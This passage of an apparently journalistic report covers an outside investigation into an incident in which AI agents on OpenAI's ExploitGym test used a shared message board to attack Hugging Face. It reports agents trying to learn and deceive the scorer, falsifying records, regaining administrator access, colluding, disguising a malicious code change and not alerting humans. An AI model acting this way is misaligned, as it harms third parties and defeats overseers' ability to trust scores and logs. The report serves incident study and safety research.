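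The agents' reasoning supports a different explanation. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held off using this method because they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer (the program that decides whether an agent has passed) would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many of them could not solve their task honestly because the weakness they were supposed to use could not be exploited. They therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

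Their inference was wrong because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. The attack thus depended on a false belief about the test, which a record of the agents' actions alone would not have revealed.

To see how common this motive was, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

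| Reason that appeared in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack in the agent's own task | 25 |
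| To help other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. They also warn that the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent could have wanted another agent's record for reasons other than the solution.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The table shows that this was part of the motive for most of them, but other evidence suggests that the scorer was the main one. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought seeing it would disqualify them. Some gave up their own chance of passing to send the others information about the scoring. An agent that was only looking for an answer would have little reason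 to do either. A model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced it, but here the reasoning is consistent with the agents' messages and behaviour.

The two explanations also suggest different fixes. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI should hide the answers better. If they were trying to get past a check that did not exist, OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to report them.

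The agents' reasoning also helps to settle whether they misunderstood what they were allowed to do. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that had concluded it was permitted. One justified itself by writing "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task and others that they had no way to do it, and an action log would not have shown these reasons.

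### Missing and falsified records

Even the larger collection had gaps. The agents' computing environments were sometimes reset, which erased part of the transcript. The investigators estimate that these resets removed 3% to 4% of the record of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also stop too early.

OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package store. Agents also shared some files through outside services. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator access to the store, so the agents could in principle have altered the messages before the copy was made. The investigators found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones.

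At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect, but do not know, that an outside process ended the runs. Because the runs ended, they cannot tell what answers those agents would have submitted or whether the deception would have worked.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, and the reasoning around them was about the automated scorer rather than human readers. The investigators cannot rule out subtler falsification, but if it had occurred, they would expect to have seen some cases of intermediate skill as well. Their first search for deception missed the falsified records. They discovered them only on the third visit, and then designed a separate search for them.

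OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

### Using AI agents to investigate AI agents

Three people could not read the 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish them all.

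The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. It searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or helping other agents without benefit. For each relevant passage, it wrote an explanation and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators read many messages and a selection of passages themselves, but the AI reports alone came to well over a thousand pages.

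The reconstruction contained errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One AI agent analyzing the evidence left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The share of agents under investigation that showed interest in tampering with their transcripts also depended on the definition used. It was at least 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones.

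Bias may have been a bigger problem. One of the attacking agents had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI review the summary, and it suggested that the first AI might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it.

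GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would not have been reading about what its own copies had done, though it could have made the same kinds of mistake.

These problems affect some findings more than others. A person can directly check who posted a message or how many messages a file was split into. Judgements about motives or how well the agents cooperated depend much more on the AI's interpretation. Even the best models name the wrong step in most long failed runs, so the investigators had good reason to call their answers preliminary.

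### Causes that outsiders could not test

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and withdrawn it from its own researchers as a safety measure. They therefore could not test the agents' influence on each other, which would have meant restarting agents from just before they read the board, with and without the messages. Without this test, it is unclear how much of the 90% participation came from the messages and how much from the model's own tendencies.

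The investigators were not asked to examine how training had produced those tendencies, so the public account comes from OpenAI. The company traces the message boards to 12 May, when an agent in training lacked a file it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. Part of the research model's training took place while agents could leave notes for each other.

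OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their tasks. One agent had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents tried to probe forbidden parts of the environment more often over time. They sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply.

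This history makes a convincing explanation, but it remains a correlation unless OpenAI repeats some of the training without those rewards.

The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger because it includes a comparison. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. An agent with an unsolvable task may keep working longer, so the two factors probably overlap.

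After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked forbidden systems under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding program that OpenAI uses in its products. The experiments changed both at once, so it is unclear which one lowered the rate. The results suggest that the test conditions contributed a great deal to the model's behavior, whatever it had learned in training.

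The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment.

### The dispute over the investigation's scope

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation, and the influence of ExploitGym. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's response and the later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

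Critics object that this left out much of what would help prevent another attack. They also doubt that the investigation was independent, because OpenAI set its limits, could remove non-public information from the report and will decide whom to invite next time. Some would prefer an outside body with powers like those of air-accident investigators.

Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others.

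They also defend the arrangement, calling OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. OpenAI twice invited them back when their data proved incomplete, answered their questions during its own inquiry, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

The investigators' coverage of the attack rose from under a third to about nine tenths, by their own measurement. That is a good answer to the complaint that they saw too little of the week they were asked to study, but not to the complaint about the excluded questions, which would have been out of scope however long they spent at OpenAI.
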